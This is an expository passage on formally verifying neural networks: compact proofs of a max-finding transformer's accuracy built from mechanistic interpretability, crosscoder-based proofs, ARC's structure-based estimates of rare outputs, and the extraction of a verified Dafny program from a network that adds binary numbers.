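Cutting a space into boxes soon produces too many cases, as it did for the invariant sets with four state variables. A proof can cover more inputs at once if it uses knowledge of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a small transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a network's weights to try to recover the algorithm it has learned. The team worked out how their transformer finds the largest number in a list, and used each part of the explanation to shorten a proof about its accuracy.

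### A transformer that finds the largest number

A transformer takes a list of tokens, which are usually pieces of text but here are whole numbers from 0 to 63. Its attention layer gives each token an attention score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' contributions. The network uses this average to calculate a score for every possible answer and outputs the highest-scoring one.

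Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. Each has a single attention layer and takes four numbers as input. On average, the networks are correct on 99.92% of lists, although each was trained on less than 2.5% of the possible lists.

The aim is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all lists. Such a bound is weaker than a contract because it allows failures. But the proofs use contracts, each guaranteeing that the network is always right on some set of lists, and then count the lists these sets cover.

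Running the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For lists of 20 numbers, the proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took.

### The explanation

By examining the weights, Gross and colleagues found that the network does three things:

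- **It attends to large numbers.** Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 3, 50, 20, 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest.
- **It copies what it attends to.** A token mostly raises the score of the answer equal to itself. This fails for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers.
- **It mostly ignores everything else.** The order of the numbers has little effect. Neither does the direct path, through which the last number influences the answer without passing through the attention layer.

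### A proof with 180,000 cases

The first compact proof uses the separation of the network into these parts. A list is pure if it contains at most one value besides its largest number and its last number. The last number needs separate treatment because the network uses it to calculate the attention scores. Suppose a list has 20 as its largest number, 12 as its last, and a 5 and a 9 in the other two places. The proof shows that the network is right on this list if it is right on the two pure lists that have the same largest and last numbers but two 5s or two 9s in the other places.

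To see why, pick a wrong answer and define its lead as its score minus the score of the right answer. The network is right if every wrong answer has a negative lead. The attention layer's part of the lead is a fraction, with the weighted contributions of the tokens on top and the total weight below. Suppose that 20 and 12 together put −40 on top and 4 below, that each 5 adds 10 on top and 1 below, and that each 9 adds 12 on top and 2 below. Then the lead is:

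- with two 5s, (−40 + 20) / (4 + 2) = −3.33;
- with two 9s, (−40 + 24) / (4 + 4) = −2;
- with a 5 and a 9, (−40 + 10 + 12) / (4 + 1 + 2) = −2.57.

In the mixed list, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are each the average of those in the two pure lists, so the fraction must lie between theirs. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases because the last number is the same. The proof assumes the worst case for the small effects of order.

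The computer therefore has to check only the pure lists. It considers every combination of largest number, last number, one other value, and how often that value occurs. There are about 180,000 combinations, and many of them share much of their arithmetic.

It then counts the lists that these cases cover. Suppose that when 20 is the largest number and 12 the last, 18 of the 20 smaller values pass the check for two copies. The network is right whenever both free places contain values from those 18. Since the 20 can be in any of the first three places, this certifies 3 × 18² = 972 lists out of 1,200.

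The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. The network may well be right on most of the remaining lists, but the proof cannot certify them.

The method also works for longer lists. On another 604 networks, the cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1% for lists of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, in under two minutes.

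The underlying theorem holds for any network of this design, whatever its weights. If the explanation did not fit some network, the calculated bound would be low but still valid.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

To do better than cubic growth, a proof can't examine three values together. Gross and colleagues therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as a group. If the largest is 50, a 45 gets only about 1/480 as much weight, so assuming that every number up to 45 makes the worst contribution any of them could make weakens the bound only slightly. But if another number is too close to the largest without equalling it, the proof counts the list as a failure. With a gap of 5, this rule alone counts 23% of all lists as failures.

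These proofs also have to find the worst cases of several quantities separately, which can make their bounds needlessly pessimistic. Suppose one quantity is 10 when the largest number is small and 0 when it is large, and another is the reverse. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the part of the second quantity that depends on the largest number into the first before taking the minimums. The table shows how much difference this makes.

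| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with separate minimums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

They tried 102 strategies in total: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. Across all of these, proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter and generally gave weaker bounds. An explanation leaves out details, and a proof that relies on it more heavily has to assume the worst case for more of them.

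Among proofs of the same kind, however, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention scores more closely followed the simple pattern of larger numbers getting higher scores. In the type of proof that showed this most clearly, the closeness of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

### How small errors add up

The table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers is a product of several matrices. One simple pattern, about 620 times as large as the next, accounts for nearly all of the product, so a proof can use that pattern and add a small allowance for error. Multiplying the matrices takes many operations, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix first and assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guaranteed accuracy trivial.

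For example, suppose each output of a layer contains an error that is the sum of 100 terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and the error is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. Now suppose a second layer multiplies 100 of these errors by +0.1 or −0.1 and adds them up. The typical total is still about 1, but the worst case is 100, and after a third layer it is 1,000. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to assume the worst case.

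Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a real network. If so, understanding the algorithm better would not remove the problem, because the errors are not part of the algorithm.

A better way of bounding the error can sometimes recover part of the loss. One group of proofs approximated the direct path and bounded the remaining error in a standard way, which guaranteed an accuracy of about 0.0003%. Adding the same amount to every answer score doesn't change the model's answer, so only the differences between scores matter. Bounding those differences instead raised the guarantee to 63.3%.

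### Human work and attempts to automate it

People found the explanation, designed the proof strategies and wrote the general theorems. The computer only inserted each network's weights and calculated the bound. This still saves work, because the same strategies applied to all 151 networks without a new explanation for each. Nobody has checked the theorems in a theorem prover such as Rocq, and Gross and colleagues leave the effects of floating-point rounding to future work.

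*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck and proposes generating them from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations across many layers as combinations of a limited set of features. A general recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof.

The recipe follows the error from layer to layer. If a layer can magnify differences by at most K, then

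new error ≤ K × old error + error added in this layer.

With K = 3 and an added error of 1 in each layer, the bound grows from 1 to 4, then 13, then 40. The researchers tried the idea on a small language model that writes simple stories and obtained meaningful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model.

Much of the added error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. When only the strongest feature for each neuron was kept, these crosscoders retained about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for ordinary ones. This may lead to tighter proofs, but it does not yet give a useful bound for a complete language model.

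Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim for a more limited guarantee in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start with an observation about one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and calculate whether it stays true when the input changes by a bounded amount. Their method handles standard transformer blocks, which are more complicated than the layer that Gross and colleagues studied, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that bound.

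### Two readings of the result

One critic, who works on formal methods for AI security, regards the compact proofs as close to a negative result. The researchers needed a great deal of ingenuity to get the computation slightly below cubic on a toy problem, and proofs of this kind would require far too much computation for the transformers in use today. The critic concludes that researchers should use formal methods to verify the ordinary software around an AI system, not the network itself.

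The cubic proof's growth rate is manageable by itself. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and lists of 1,000 tokens, the proof would take roughly 10²¹ operations, under 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The greater difficulty is that the proof applies only to a network with one attention layer and a simple task. Nobody has a comparably complete explanation of a large language model, and worst-case errors could grow across many more layers.

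Gross and colleagues asked whether formal reasoning about a network can be more efficient than brute force at all, and for their networks it clearly can. They do not claim to know whether the approach will scale. They treat proof length and the tightness of the bound as a measure of how well people understand a network, so a poor bound indicates a gap in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as a way to assess explanations for accuracy and simplicity. Assessing explanations this way is valuable even if nobody ever proves anything about a large model, though it would not make such a model safe.

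### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid the accumulated errors is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is pursuing this approach. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of using an explanation of a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would.

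ARC is particularly interested in the probability of a catastrophic output, which may be too small for sampling to detect. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

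If we estimate a network's average output by running it on n random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by n. The general conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately in about the same time. The explanation could contain the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to answer questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

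The algorithm must also reason from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it tries are representative. Suppose a network reads 100 bits but its output depends only on the first 10. Given an explanation that includes this fact, the algorithm can compute the exact average output by running the network on the 1,024 possible combinations of those 10 bits. If the output is 0 or 1 about equally often, an average estimated from 1,024 random inputs would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points.

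Such an estimator can treat errors as independent unless the explanation gives a reason not to. In the example with random signs, it would estimate the error after three layers as about 1 instead of 1,000. But the estimate can be wrong if the errors happen to add up rather than cancel, so it cannot replace a proof that something never happens.

The explanation does not have to make sense to a person, and ARC hopes that an algorithm can build it while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training. So far this is mostly a conjecture. ARC has no formal definition of reasoning from structure, and its clearest reported success is on a mathematical problem with random data, estimating the size of a region bounded by randomly chosen planes.

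### Translating a network into a verified program

Another option is to extract the algorithm from the network and prove it correct as an ordinary program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes how his group trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers, then used an automatic tool to extract the learned algorithm as a Python program. The group translated this into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the program adds all binary numbers correctly, including those longer than any in the training data.

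The algorithm is the one children learn at school. It goes through the digits from right to left, adds each pair and carries a 1 when necessary. A proof that such a loop is correct can use this inductive invariant after k digits:

sum of the parts read so far = number written so far + carry × 2ᵏ.

Before the first digit, every term in the equation is 0, including the one with 2⁰, which is multiplied by the carry of 0. In each step, the two new digits and the old carry add up to the digit written plus twice the new carry, so the equation still holds. The carry is a variable in the program, but for a recurrent network, the same statement would have to describe it in terms of stored decimal values and weights.

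The proof covers only the program, and the network might behave differently on some untested input. Tegmark's proposal avoids this problem by replacing the network with the program, whereas the programs that imitate controllers are used only as guards.

Tegmark calls the addition example a toy, and one success does not show how often the translation works. Gross and colleagues note that their transformers are considerably larger than the recurrent networks used in this line of research. The approach also needs a specification, which is one line of mathematics for addition but is missing for tasks such as image classification.
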